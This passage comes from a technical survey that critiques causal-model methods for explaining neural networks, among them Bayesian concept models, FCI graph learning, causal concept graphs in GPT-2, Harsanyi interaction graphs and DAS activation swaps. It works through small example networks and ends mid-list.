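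The researchers pool and bin to keep the tables small. A variable with $n$ two-valued parents needs a table with $2^n$ rows. If the 14 listed concepts are all the active ones, the largest table has 16 rows, but a variable with 20 parents would need over a million. Narendra, Sankaran and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Deep Learning Models using Causal Inference*, wanted a variable for every filter, with no autoencoder to reduce the number. In one layer of VGG19, a standard image classifier, each filter had 256 parents, so a single table would have needed about $10^{77}$ rows. They fitted regression functions instead, which avoid the large tables, but the chosen form of the function limits how the parents can combine.

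### Ranking concepts by their expected causal effect

Once the tables are in place, a user can query the model. Harradon and colleagues rank concepts by their expected causal effect on the output. For a concept $X$ with the value $x$, an output $y$ and some evidence $Z$, they first define

$$\mathrm{Effect}(x \to y, Z) = P(y \mid do(x), Z_X) - P(y \mid Z_X)$$

where $Z_X$ is the evidence about variables that $X$ doesn't influence. This is the change in the probability of $y$ when someone sets $X$ to $x$, compared with leaving $X$ alone. The expected causal effect averages it over the values of $X$, weighted by how likely each value is given all the evidence:

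$$\sum_x P(x \mid Z)\, \mathrm{Effect}(x \to y, Z)$$

For version A, the Bayesian causal model can have just three variables, with arrows from $h_1$ and $h_2$ to the output. Unit $h_1$ is 1 with probability 0.25, and unit $h_2$ is 1 with probability 0.5. Without interventions, the output is 1 with probability 0.625.

| Intervention | Probability of output 1 | Effect | Weight without evidence | Weight given output 1 |
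|---|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1 = 1$ | 1 | +0.375 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| $h_1 = 0$ | 0.5 | −0.125 | 0.75 | 0.6 |
| $h_2 = 1$ | 1 | +0.375 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| $h_2 = 0$ | 0.25 | −0.375 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Without evidence, the expected effect of $h_1$ is $0.25 \times 0.375 - 0.75 \times 0.125 = 0$, and the expected effect of $h_2$ is also 0. Given that the output is 1, the expected effects are 0.075 for $h_1$ and 0.225 for $h_2$.

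The zeros aren't peculiar to this network. If $X$ and the output have no common cause, setting $X$ to $x$ gives the same probabilities as observing $x$, so

$$\sum_x P(x)\,P(y \mid do(x)) - P(y) = \sum_x P(x)\,P(y \mid x) - P(y) = 0$$

The expected effect of every unconfounded cause is therefore zero without evidence, however strong the cause is. With the output as evidence, the same substitution gives

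$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}_x\big[P(y \mid x)\big]}{P(y)}$$

which is the variance of $P(y \mid x)$ over the values of $X$, divided by the overall probability of $y$. A variance can't be negative, so for these causes the measure doesn't show whether a concept makes the output more or less likely. Replacing $h_2$ with the opposite variable, "$c$ is 0", still gives 0.225.

With a common cause, the expected effect without evidence can be positive even for something that makes the outcome less likely. In the winter road example, gritting halves the risk of a slippery road, but its expected effect on slipperiness is +0.064. This is because the road is slippery on 11% of nights when the council grits by the forecast, but would be slippery on 17.4% if it gritted equally often at random. Concepts in the later layers of a classifier share parents, so a positive value for one of them could arise in the same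 way.

A more common measure is the causal concept effect, which *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) describes. It is the average output with the concept switched on minus the average with it switched off. This gives 0.5 for $h_1$, 0.75 for $h_2$, −0.75 for "$c$ is 0" and −0.1 for gritting. The effect can be positive or negative, and it can be non-zero without any evidence.

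Harradon and colleagues chose their measure partly to explain individual images, for which the evidence matters. On the input $a = b = 1$, $c = 0$, with the other hidden value as evidence, $h_1$ has an effect of 0.75 and $h_2$ has none, which correctly identifies $h_1$ as the reason for the output. On $a = b = c = 1$, however, both have an effect of zero, because either alone would be enough to produce the output. Likewise, if a photograph contains two signs of a pedestrian and each is sufficient, both could rank low.

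### The results for pedestrians and birds

The researchers applied the method to VGG19, trained on 200 bird species; to VGG16, a similar network trained to recognise pedestrians in the Inria data set; and to JN6, a small six-layer network trained on the same pedestrian data. They published a full ranking of concepts for VGG16. The table gives the strongest concept from each autoencoder and the weakest concept overall.

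| Autoencoder, counted from the input | Concept | Expected causal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth | Feature 6 | 0.175 |
| Fourth | Feature 3, "outline" | 0.097 |
| Third | Feature 10 | 0.057 |
| Second | Feature 3 | 0.028 |
| First | Feature 27 | 0.017 |
| Fourth | Feature 28, "feet" | 0.0007 |

For one photograph, the outline concept had the largest effect, 0.13. Harradon and colleagues suggest that the low value for feet may mean visible feet matter little to the classifier.

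The averages are hard to interpret because the paper doesn't state which evidence they depend on. In version A, the value for $h_1$ is 0 without evidence and 0.075 given output 1. It is 0.19 if we take the other hidden value as evidence, calculate the effect on each input's actual output, and average over all inputs.

The ranking also closely follows the depth of the layers. The strongest effect falls by roughly 40 to 50% with each step back from the output. Early concepts may matter less individually, but the way the model is built could produce the same pattern. In a chain of two-valued variables, the effects of the links multiply. If one concept raises the probability of a second by 0.6, and the second raises the probability of the output by 0.6, the first raises the probability of the output by only 0.36. Pooling and binning weaken each link, so they would make the earliest concepts look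 the least important.

For each concept image, the researchers display the photograph it came from and the photographs with the most similar concept images, and a person names the concept by deciding what the photographs have in common. They found a concept for birds' heads in the first autoencoder and one for body colour in the second. But similar photographs may share several things, and nobody checked the names against labels for feet or heads. The paper gives neither a name nor a picture for the concept with the largest effect on the pedestrian classifier, so the top entry in the ranking explains little to a reader.

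Defining the concept first avoids this problem. In *Cause and Effect*, Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili (2021) define a concept with examples, such as images with and without a stethoscope. They take a copy of the network's later layers and train it to detect the concept from the activations at a chosen layer. If it can't, they conclude that the network could not have used the concept from that layer onwards. If it can, this shows only that the information is available. They call a concept "necessary" for a class if every input assigned to that class has it, but this is also only an association, which can hold without the concept causing the classification.

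### Whether the fitted model predicts new interventions

Harradon and colleagues don't report how well the fitted model predicts the classifier's outputs under interventions they didn't use to fit it. They say two bins were enough to maximise the probability of the data under their model, but a model can fit its data well and still fail on new combinations. In the terms of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, they propose a surrogate and a set of questions to answer with it, but don't measure the error in the answers.

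They already had the data for such a test. They could have held out some runs, such as those with particular pairs of concepts zeroed, and compared the model's predictions with the classifier's actual outputs. For single concepts, they could have used an even simpler check. Because the zeroing was random, the difference in average output between runs with and without "feet" zeroed estimates the effect of removing that concept, without needing the Bayesian model. If the model's prediction for the same intervention differed greatly from this estimate, that would show that the tables or arrows were wrong. *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (2020), a survey, also cautioned that the learned graphs might be hard to trust.

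Narendra and colleagues partly checked their own model. They too generated data for fitting by zeroing a random 10% of the filters in a layer, and in one version they reduced each filter's response to a single bit. They then compared the accuracy of the fitted models with that of the original networks on small photographs from ten classes.

| Network | Accuracy of the network | Accuracy of the fitted model |
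|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 91% | 90% |
| LeNet-5 | 71% | 83% |
| ResNet-32 | 92% | 73% |

The result for VGG19 is encouraging, but the fitted model for LeNet-5 is more accurate than the network itself, which is suspicious. If both accuracies were measured on the same images, the model must disagree with the network on at least 12% of them, so its higher accuracy makes it a worse description of the network. For ResNet-32, the disagreement is at least 20%. The check also uses ordinary images, and a model can do well on these but still predict the effects of interventions badly.

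Narendra and colleagues also report that random forests predicted the single bits in VGG19 with 98.7% accuracy on average, and 72.2% for the worst filter. Each bit is 1 unless the response is well above its average size. If the sizes followed a bell curve and the cut-off were one standard deviation above the mean, always guessing 1 would be right 84% of the time. The average accuracy is well above that, but it overstates how much the forests had to learn.

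### Whether zeroing leaves the activations normal

Setting part of a network to zero can produce a state that no input would cause, and the output is then poor evidence of how the network normally works. In version B, the input $a = b = 0$, $c = 1$ gives the hidden values (0.71, −0.71). Zeroing the first unit leaves (0, −0.71), which no input produces. In the old coordinates this is $h_1 = -0.5$ and $h_2 = 0.5$, so the value for "$a$ and $b$" is below the 0 that represents false.

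*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) warns that zeroing can push a model far from its usual activations, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that zero has no special status for a model. Averages and swapped values keep whatever is constant across the inputs, so they remove only the information that distinguishes one input from another. Researchers can also use the constant that least harms the model's performance, as *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) does.

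Harradon and colleagues anticipate this objection and agree that intervening directly on activations would break the correlations between them and could give misleading results. Instead, they zero the code and let the decoder rebuild the activations, expecting it to restore the normal correlations. For version B, this would work if the autoencoder had found $h_1$ and $h_2$ as its two concepts, because zeroing either one and decoding would always give a state that some input produces. Zero is also a more natural value in their codes than in most layers, since training pushes each concept image towards zero wherever its feature is absent.

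This reply works only if the concepts can vary independently. If two concept images are almost always active together, zeroing one of them gives a code that no photograph would produce and that the decoder wasn't trained on. The researchers acknowledge that their autoencoders, which have only a few convolutional layers, don't encode the picture completely, and for that reason they only zero whole concept images. They don't compare the decoded activations with those from real photographs. They could also copy concept images from other photographs, which would let them switch concepts on as well as off, although these swaps can push activations outside their normal range too.

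### Tests on users

The same group later tested its explanations on 22 people in *Evaluation of an AI System Explanation Interface* (Tittle, Niehaus and colleagues, 2019). Participants did a pedestrian classification task with an interface called CAMEL (Causal Models to Explain Learning), which uses a causal model to describe a classifier's output. The explanations increased participants' trust in the system and their acceptance of it, but participants became no better at predicting what it would do. If the explanations had given them an accurate picture of the classifier, we would expect some improvement. It is risky for people to trust a system more without getting better at predicting it, particularly when nobody has tested the causal model against the network.

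Ratings in later studies have the same weakness. They measure how convincing an explanation is, and an unfaithful explanation could also score well. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Increasing User Trust in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Druce, Harradon and Tittle, 2021) also reports higher trust and acceptance for explanations of a game-playing agent. In *CausalXRL* (2026), participants rated causal explanations of such agents' individual decisions at 4.63 on average for helping them understand what the agents were doing and 4.75 for reliability.

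*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) describes a better test. Participants defended a base in the strategy game StarCraft II and could hand some of their units to an AI agent. The researchers had built specific failures into the agent. For example, it stopped attacking when an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. After seeing causal explanations, participants understood better when the agent would fail, and they performed better with it. Some drew enemies out of the bottom left so that the agent would keep fighting. Because the researchers had planted the rule themselves, this success is evidence that the explanations conveyed something true about the agent.

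The causal model in that study was quite different from the 2018 one. Its variables described the game in players' terms, such as the number of enemies in an area, and the researchers fitted it to the agent's actions. The study therefore shows that a causal summary of behaviour can be useful, but it does not test whether concepts taken from activations match a network's internals. Druce and colleagues leave adding internal activations to future work.

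They had also found an agent that played the arcade game Amidar about as well as a person, but they couldn't sensibly explain its moves with their method. Its score collapsed when they removed enemies or marked parts of the board as already visited, and they concluded that it had memorised good moves for familiar situations. A causal model with a variable for "enemy nearby" would have been wrong about this agent however carefully they fitted it, because the agent had no consistent response to enemies.

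## Learning the causal graph from concepts and outputs

Harradon and colleagues fixed the arrows of their Bayesian causal model in advance, following the order of the network's layers. Other researchers infer the structure from data. Some learn arrows between concepts, and others look for the combinations of inputs that account for a network's output.

### From annotated images to arrows

Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, explain image classifiers without looking inside them. They take images that people have already annotated with features such as wing shape, record the classifier's prediction $\hat{Y}$ for each image, and learn a causal graph over the features and the prediction.

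Their algorithm, FCI (Fast Causal Inference), begins with an edge between every pair of variables. It deletes an edge if the two variables are statistically independent, either overall or among cases where certain other variables have the same values. The pattern of deletions then determines where the arrowheads go. The researchers also constrain the algorithm so that a prediction can't cause anything in the image.

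Annotations are always incomplete, so FCI allows for hidden common causes (confounding). The graph it outputs can contain several types of edge between a feature $Z$ and the prediction.

| Edge | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $Z \to \hat{Y}$ | The feature is a cause of the prediction |
| $Z \leftrightarrow \hat{Y}$ | The feature isn't a cause, but something hidden influences both |
| $Z \circ\!\!\to \hat{Y}$ | The feature is a cause, or something hidden influences both, or both are true |
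| None | The feature is independent of the prediction, at least once certain other features are held fixed |

The researchers first tested this on 5,000 simulated images of bars, circles and rectangles. Each image's label is partly random and otherwise depends only on whether there is a vertical bar and whether there is a circle. Rectangles are more common when there is a horizontal bar or a circle, so they are correlated with the label but don't affect it. ResNet18, trained to predict the label from the pixels, was right on 81% of new images. Based on the simulation's formulas, the best possible rule, "vertical bar or circle", would also be right about 81% of the time, so the network had probably learned something close to that rule.

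They then ran FCI on the network's predictions and all the shapes except circles. FCI marked vertical bars as a possible cause of the prediction ($\circ\!\!\to$) and linked rectangles to the prediction through a hidden common cause ($\leftrightarrow$). Both results are correct, and the hidden cause is the omitted circle.

Horizontal bars make this possible because they raise the probability of a rectangle. If rectangles influenced the prediction, horizontal bars would too. But a horizontal bar makes no difference to the prediction, whether or not the image has a vertical bar. So rectangles can't influence the prediction, and their association with it must come from something that isn't on the list.

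This argument needs the faithfulness assumption, which rules out exact cancellations like the one on the winter road. If horizontal bars influenced the prediction by two routes that cancelled, FCI would give the wrong result. Sani and colleagues also assume that no feature determines another. Suppose we annotate the small network's inputs with both "$c$ is 1" and "$c$ is 0". Once either feature is fixed, the other can't vary, so each looks independent of the output given the other. FCI could then delete the edges between both features and the output, although the output depends on $c$.

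### Birds and chest X-rays

For a test on real photographs, the researchers sorted bird species into nine groups and trained ResNet18 on a data set of 3,538 images. It classified 87% of the test images correctly. They condensed 312 yes-or-no annotations into 26 features, resampled the data 50 times and ran FCI on each sample. FCI most consistently marked wing shape, wing pattern and tail shape as causes or possible causes.

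They did the same for a network that detects pneumonia, using 239 chest X-rays and seven findings from radiologists' reports. The network was right on about 75% of its test images, with an uncertainty of around six percentage points either way because there were only about 50 images. Over 100 resamples, the most stable results were for atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue), infiltration and effusion (fluid around the lung). The researchers find this reassuring because all three are relevant to pneumonia.

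The X-ray result is weaker than it looks. The 119 images without pneumonia came from patients whose reports listed no findings, so by the researchers' labelling rule they should have none of the seven features. Any finding common among the pneumonia patients will therefore be associated with a correct prediction. A network that recognised the pneumonia patients by something unannotated, such as the type of scanner, would show the same association. FCI's "possible cause" edge allows for this, but the researchers count "cause" and "possible cause" together when they measure stability, so a high value doesn't rule out confounding.

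Sani and colleagues also ran LIME and SHAP, two popular feature-importance methods, on the same classifiers. SHAP divides a prediction among the input features. Both methods highlighted regions of the image, such as the body of the bird or large parts of the lung. Wing shape and wing pattern occupy the same pixels, so you can't tell from a highlighted wing which of them mattered. Named features have the advantage of separating the two, but the comparison is uneven because FCI had human annotations and the other methods had only pixels. The researchers judged the results by eye on a few examples and had no measure of which explanation was more accurate.

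The procedure doesn't examine the network's internals, although the researchers hope that their graph captures some of the network's "inner workings". FCI would give the same result for any two networks with the same outputs. For the small network, it would mark $a$, $b$ and $c$ as possible causes in both version A and version B. If the annotators had supplied the rival graph's variables, "$a$ or $c$" and "$b$ or $c$", FCI would mark both as possible causes, although the hidden layer encodes neither.

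This can be an advantage for an auditor, since the method works on a company's private model as long as its predictions are available. But an auditor who can submit new images can test the model more directly, by editing an image and checking whether the output changes. Sani and colleagues describe how users of a Google image-labelling service found that it labelled a thermometer in a dark-skinned hand a "gun". When someone crudely lightened the skin in the picture, the label changed to "monocular". *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (2019) proposes the causal concept effect, which measures such changes. For example, cars may often appear in photographs of bicycles, but if removing the cars leaves the classifier's output for "bicycle" virtually unchanged, the classifier doesn't rely on them. Sani and colleagues leave such checks on their own graphs to future work,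 because the checks would need realistic edits, such as adding an effusion to an X-ray without changing anything unrelated.

### Arrows between the features of a language model

Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026), in *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, do use a network's activations. They want to know how concepts inside GPT-2 Medium, a model with 355 million parameters, affect one another as it works through a question. They took 300 questions from each of three reasoning data sets and built a separate graph for each set:

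1. Run each question through GPT-2 and average the activations of layer 12 over all tokens.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder that re-expresses this average as 256 features, of which exactly 13 are active for any question.
3. Keep the 64 features that are active most often.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts every feature from the others, with few arrows and no loops.

Let $C$ be a table with a row for each question and a column for each feature, and let $W_{ij}$ be the weight of the arrow from feature $i$ to feature $j$. The fit minimises

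$$\|C - CW\|_F^2 + \lambda_1 \|W\|_1 + \lambda_2\, h(W)$$

The first term is the squared error of the predictions, the second penalises large weights, which limits the number of arrows, and $h(W)$ is zero only if the graph has no loops. The researchers credit their formula for $h$ to the DAGMA method, but it is the older formula that *DAGMA* (2022) was meant to replace. The fitted graphs have between 226 and 260 arrows.

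To test whether a graph identifies influential features, Meherab and colleagues define the effect of removing feature $i$. Let $D_i$ be the set of features that $i$ points to with a weight above 0.01. The effect is

$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{|D_i|} \sum_{j \in D_i} \Big\| [CW]_{\cdot j}\big|_{c_i = 0} - [CW]_{\cdot j}\big|_{\text{orig}} \Big\|_1$$

The quantity that changes here is $CW$, which is the linear model's prediction. GPT-2 doesn't appear in the formula. Setting $c_i$ to zero removes one term, $C_{ni}W_{ij}$, from the prediction for each question $n$. Activations are never negative, so the whole expression simplifies to

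$$\Delta_i = \Big(\sum_n C_{ni}\Big) \times \frac{1}{|D_i|}\sum_{j \in D_i} W_{ij}$$

This is the feature's total activation multiplied by the average weight of its outgoing arrows. Anyone with the table and the fitted weights can calculate it without rerunning GPT-2.

Fitting the same linear model to the hidden units $h_1$ and $h_2$ of version A over the eight inputs gives a misleading arrow from $h_1$ to $h_2$, with a weight of about 0.5. The two units are independent, and neither affects the other. The model as written has no constant term, so without the arrow it would always predict zero for $h_2$. Using $h_1$ gives better predictions than that, so the arrow appears. Setting $h_1$ to zero changes the linear model's predictions for $h_2$ by a total of 1, but in the network it doesn't change $h_2$ on any input.

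The direction of the arrow isn't informative either. With two features, this kind of fit tends to draw the arrow from the one with the smaller average square, so multiplying a feature by ten can reverse it. *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (2021) describes a similar problem in other continuous methods for learning causal graphs. These methods can rely on differences in variance, and they do worse once the variables are on a common scale. Meherab and colleagues don't report putting their features on a common scale.

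Arrows inside a single layer have a more basic problem. GPT-2 computes all of layer 12 from the layer below, so one feature in layer 12 can't affect another in the same layer. An arrow between them can at best reflect shared causes earlier in the network.

### What a fidelity score of 5.65 measures

The Causal Fidelity Score compares 20 features that have many outgoing arrows with 20 random ones. For each pair, the researchers divide the chosen feature's effect by the random one's, treating any random effect below 0.001 as 0.001 and capping the ratio at 10. The score is the average ratio over the pairs. Over five training runs on each data set, features chosen for their outgoing arrows scored 5.65. Features with the most variable activations scored 3.38, those with the largest activations 2.48, and random ones 1.03.

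The graph has an advantage here because it both selects the features and supplies the weights that determine their effects. Meherab and colleagues say that many ratios reach the cap because random features often have no outgoing arrows, so they call the score a lower bound. But suppose 52% of the random features had no arrows and each of the others had exactly the same effect as the chosen feature in its pair. The score would be $0.52 \times 10 + 0.48 \times 1$, or about 5.7, and would show only that the chosen features have arrows. The researchers suggest a cleaner version that draws random features only from those with outgoing arrows.

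The score for random features is also hard to reconcile with this account. If half the features had no arrows, a feature with arrows would be divided by one without in a quarter of random pairs, and those pairs alone would bring the average to 2.5. The reported value is 1.032 on all three data sets, with the same spread each time, even though each data set has its own graph.

The researchers also acknowledge that their model is linear while GPT-2 is not, that they studied one layer of one model, and that the methods they compared with are simplified. The method they name after ROME, a technique for locating facts in language models, ranks features by variance and omits ROME's procedure of running the model on corrupted inputs. A bug also affected their check on whether the features were less correlated after a change to the training. For one data set, LogiQA, their chart shows prompts of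 nearly zero words because the context is stored separately. If GPT-2 received the prompts in that form, it is odd that LogiQA has the highest score. The researchers attribute that score to the data set's clean deductive structure.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that evidence about associations can't support claims about interventions. They count sparse autoencoder features as associational evidence, because training finds one compact way to reconstruct the activations but doesn't show that it is the only one. By this standard, the Causal Concept Graphs describe associations in a table of activations. To test the graphs as claims about GPT-2, the researchers would have to zero a feature in layer 12, run the remaining layers, and check whether features in a later layer change as a graph that spans layers predicts.

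### Matching a network on every masked input

Ren, Li and colleagues at Shanghai Jiao Tong University (2021), in *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs*, explain a network's output on one input at a time, such as a sentence of $n$ words. They mask every subset of the words by replacing them with a neutral value, which gives $2^n$ versions of the sentence, and record the network's output $v(S)$ when only the words in the set $S$ are present. They prove that their causal graph reproduces all $2^n$ outputs exactly.

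Their causal graph has three layers. The bottom layer has a node for each word, which is 1 if the word is present. The middle layer has a node for each set of words, which is 1 only if they are all present. In "sit down and take it easy", for instance, the set "take", "it", "easy" might push the output towards a positive meaning. The top node adds up the weights of all the active sets. The weight of a set $S$ comes from a formula in game theory, the Harsanyi dividend:

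$$w_S = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S| - |T|}\, v(T)$$

The researchers prove that this graph gives the network's exact output on all $2^n$ masked inputs and conclude that the graph encodes the same logic as the network.

The exact match follows from the number of weights. Start with everything masked, and set $w_\emptyset = v(\emptyset)$. Next, give each single word the weight $v(\{i\}) - w_\emptyset$, so that the graph is right when only that word is present. Then give each pair whatever is still missing, and continue with larger sets. Each masked input brings one new weight, so it is always possible to make up the difference. The Harsanyi dividend is the formula for this leftover, as one can check by adding up the weights of all subsets of $S$ and collecting the terms that contain each $v(U)$:

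$$\sum_{T \subseteq S} w_T = \sum_{U \subseteq S} v(U) \sum_{U \subseteq T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|T| - |U|} = v(S)$$

The inner sum is 1 when $U = S$. Otherwise there are as many even-sized additions to $U$ as odd-sized ones, so they cancel.

This derivation uses no property of $v$, so the match is just as exact for an untrained network or a list of $2^n$ random numbers. The researchers report an error of about $10^{-11}$ for their graph on one of their tabular data sets, compared with values in the hundreds or thousands for other methods. That figure is rounding error, and we can learn little from the comparison about which method describes the network best.

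For the small network with $a = b = c = 1$ and a masked value of 0, all but three of the eight weights are zero. The graph is

$$c + ab - abc$$

Either of two conditions makes the output 1, and the last term stops it from reaching 2 when both hold. The network has no such step, because it only checks whether a sum exceeds a threshold. The rival network, which computes "$a$ or $c$" and "$b$ or $c$", has the same graph because it gives the same outputs.

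### How few terms are enough

A small number of weights often approximates a network's output nearly as well as all $2^n$. Ren and colleagues found that 10 to 100 sets were usually enough. To check whether the method finds the right sets, they also tested it on functions where those sets are known, such as $x_1x_3 + x_3x_4x_5 + x_4x_6$, and it recovered all of them. For networks trained to imitate functions of this kind, the overlap with the known sets was 97 or 98%, compared with 87 to 90% for the best alternative.

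Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, counted how many sets of words had large weights in three language models. They chose ten words to mask in each sentence, which gives 1,024 possible sets. On average, about 29, 51 and 30 of these sets had weights at least 5% as large as the largest. This count alone doesn't guarantee a good approximation, because nearly a thousand small weights could still add up to a lot.

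The same paper proves that the number of large weights must be limited if three conditions hold: very large sets have no effect, the network's average confidence rises as more of the input is visible, and that confidence doesn't fall too steeply as more is masked. The confidence condition held for 85 to 90% of the sentences. The proof doesn't depend on the network's design or internal features, and the researchers attribute the small number of terms to the task. Two networks with quite different internals can therefore have the same short graph.

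How short a graph can be also depends on the terms it may use. A network might recognise the sky by checking whether any of ten patches is blue, which a single unit can easily do. Expressing this check using only terms for "all of these are present" takes 1,023 weights. *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) adds terms for "any of these is present", which reduces the number of weights to one.

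Other researchers use a Fourier transform, whose terms depend on whether the number of masked inputs in a set is odd or even. The table gives the number of non-zero terms for three functions of ten inputs.

| Output is 1 when … | "All present" terms | Fourier terms |
|---|---|---|
| all ten inputs are present | 1 | 1,024 |
| any input is present | 1,023 | 1,024 |
| an odd number of inputs are present | 1,023 | 2 |

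A short graph is therefore evidence that the network's behaviour can be described simply using the chosen concepts, but not that the network computes those concepts.

The graph also depends on the values used to mask the inputs. *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values* (Ren, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of the function $(x_p - 2)(x_q - 3)$ at $x_p = 3$ and $x_q = 4$. If masking sets the inputs to 2 and 3, the graph has one term, with a weight of 1. If it sets both to 1, the graph has four terms, with weights 2, −4, −3 and 6. Both graphs match the function on every masked input. The researchers choose the masking values that make the graph as simple as possible. This is reasonable, but it means that part of the graph's simplicity comes from the search for masking values.

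A better test is to fit a small graph on some masked inputs and predict the output on others. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal et al., 2025) does this for inputs of up to 512 words, which have too many masked versions to run them all. It runs the model on a random sample of masked versions, fits a set of decision trees to the outputs, and extracts the largest Fourier terms from the trees. About 200 of the extracted terms were as accurate as the full set. On 1,000 new masks for each input, the method explained the output about 15 to 25% better than a linear model that gives each word a separate weight. It also needed about a tenth as many model runs as *SPEX* (2025), an earlier method that searches for the Fourier terms directly.

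These predictions could have been wrong, so their success is evidence that a few combinations of words account for most of the output on that input. Each graph applies to only one input, and Butler and colleagues say their method identifies which combinations matter but not how the model computes with them. In one case study, they get closer to the network's internals by masking attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens, instead of words. On a question-answering task, the fitted terms let them remove more heads from Llama-3.1-8B than a model without interactions did. These masks are interventions on the network, so the terms describe which heads matter together, but not what each head computes.

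## When a high alignment score does not show a faithful explanation

Unlike fitting a graph to a network's outputs, swapping activations tests the network's internals. But a search such as DAS tries a huge number of directions and keeps the one that makes the most swaps succeed. Some directions make swaps succeed for reasons that have little to do with how the network normally works, and a researcher can't tell them apart from the right one by IIA alone.

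### A direction that matters only during a swap

A swap along a direction changes the output only if the source and the base have different values along it and later parts of the network respond to that direction. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that a direction can get these two properties from two unrelated places.

Their smallest example is a network that outputs the number it receives. Its hidden units are $h = (x, 0, x)$ and its output is $2h_2 + h_3$. The unit $h_1$ copies the input but has no effect on the output, so it is disconnected. The unit $h_2$ is always zero, but changing it would change the output, so it is dormant. Only $h_3$ carries the input to the output.

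If the base is 1 and the source is 5, swapping $h_3$ changes the output to 5, as it should. Swapping along $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which lies halfway between the disconnected unit and the dormant one, also gives 5, although $v$ has nothing to do with how the network computes its output. The source activations minus the base activations are (4, 0, 4), and the part along $v$ is (2, 2, 0). Adding that to the base activations (1, 0, 1) gives (3, 2, 1), so the output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. Swapping $h_1$ or $h_2$ alone does not change the output.

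Makelov and colleagues found a similar direction in GPT-2, on the task of identifying which of two people in a sentence receives something. According to an earlier analysis, attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in layers 9 to 11 use this signal to pick the other name. The MLP in layer 8 (the part of the layer that processes each token separately) lies between these two groups of heads but seemed to contribute almost nothing. Makelov's team used DAS to find one direction in this MLP's hidden units and another in the residual stream, the running total of the outputs from every part of the model. The base and the source differed only in the order of the names, for example "Mary and John" in one and "John and Mary" in the other.

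GPT-2 normally prefers the right name by odds of about 33 to 1. The table shows the average percentage fall in the logarithm of these odds and the share of answers that switched to the wrong name. A fall of 100% would mean that the model had no preference left.

| Activations swapped | Fall in preference | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| All hidden units of the MLP | −8% | 0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
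| Only the part of this direction that the MLP passes on | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Only the part that the MLP discards | 0% | 0% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Swapping one direction inside the MLP removed almost half of GPT-2's preference for the right name, although swapping the whole MLP made the model slightly more confident in that name. Most of the direction's effect depends on the part of it that the MLP discards, even though this part has no effect by itself. The MLP compresses 3,072 hidden units into 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of its hidden dimensions have no effect on the rest of the model. DAS therefore searches a space with many disconnected directions.

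The MLP direction switches only 4.2% of answers, so it fails if judged by IIA alone. Makelov and colleagues argue that the result still matters because several parts of a model often contribute to the same signal, and three parts with this effect would be enough to change the answer.

Other researchers had found that a small change to one layer's weights can replace a fact in a language model even when the layer doesn't seem to store it. Makelov and colleagues also use the mechanism to explain this result. They show that swapping along one direction is roughly equivalent to such an edit. An edit can therefore work by activating a dormant direction, so its success doesn't show where the model stores the fact.

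### A correct direction can look like an illusion

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) argues that intuitive and desirable explanations can also count as illusions under this definition, and that the cases found in practice result from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. According to *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a central point of the reply is that a faithful direction needn't be perpendicular to the directions that later layers ignore.

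Version A of the small network illustrates this. By construction, $h_1$ holds "$a$ and $b$". The output depends on $h_1 + h_2$, so raising one unit and lowering the other by the same amount does not change it. Suppose the base is $a = b = 1$, $c = 0$, with hidden values (1, 0), and the source is $a = b = 0$, $c = 1$, with hidden values (0, 1). Both pairs of hidden values sum to 1, so they differ only along the direction that does not affect the output. Replacing both of the base's hidden values with the source's leaves the output at 1. Replacing $h_1$ alone gives (0, 0) and changes the output to 0, as the graph predicts. On this pair, $h_1$ looks just like the MLP direction in GPT-2, even though $h_1$ is the correct unit to align with "$a$ and $b$".

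On the 12 pairs where the output should change, swapping only the part of $h_1$ that the output depends on succeeds on nine. It fails on the other three, which are the pair above and two like it. A researcher who tested only those three would wrongly reject $h_1$.

Makelov and colleagues accept part of this. They note that the labels in their three-unit network are arbitrary, because rotating the hidden layer makes $v$ play the role of $h_3$. They also give an equivalent description of the GPT-2 result, in which two signals in the MLP about the order of the names normally cancel. The disagreement is about whether such signals exist. In version A, two signals cancel because the inputs differ in two ways, in "$a$ and $b$" and in $c$. The GPT-2 prompts differ in only one way. Makelov and colleagues expect to find such a direction in every MLP between two parts that communicate a feature, and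 it seems unlikely that all of these MLPs contain perfectly cancelling signals. Their reading of the GPT-2 result is therefore more plausible, but their test can't settle every case. It is a warning sign when swapping a small part of a component has a much larger effect than swapping the whole component.

### Maps that can fit any graph

An invertible non-linear map can find variables that a rotation misses, but Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that such maps can find almost anything. If the map can be any invertible function, every graph that solves the task is an abstraction of every network that meets five conditions:

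- The possible inputs are countable, as sentences and digital images are.
- No two inputs give the same activations in any layer.
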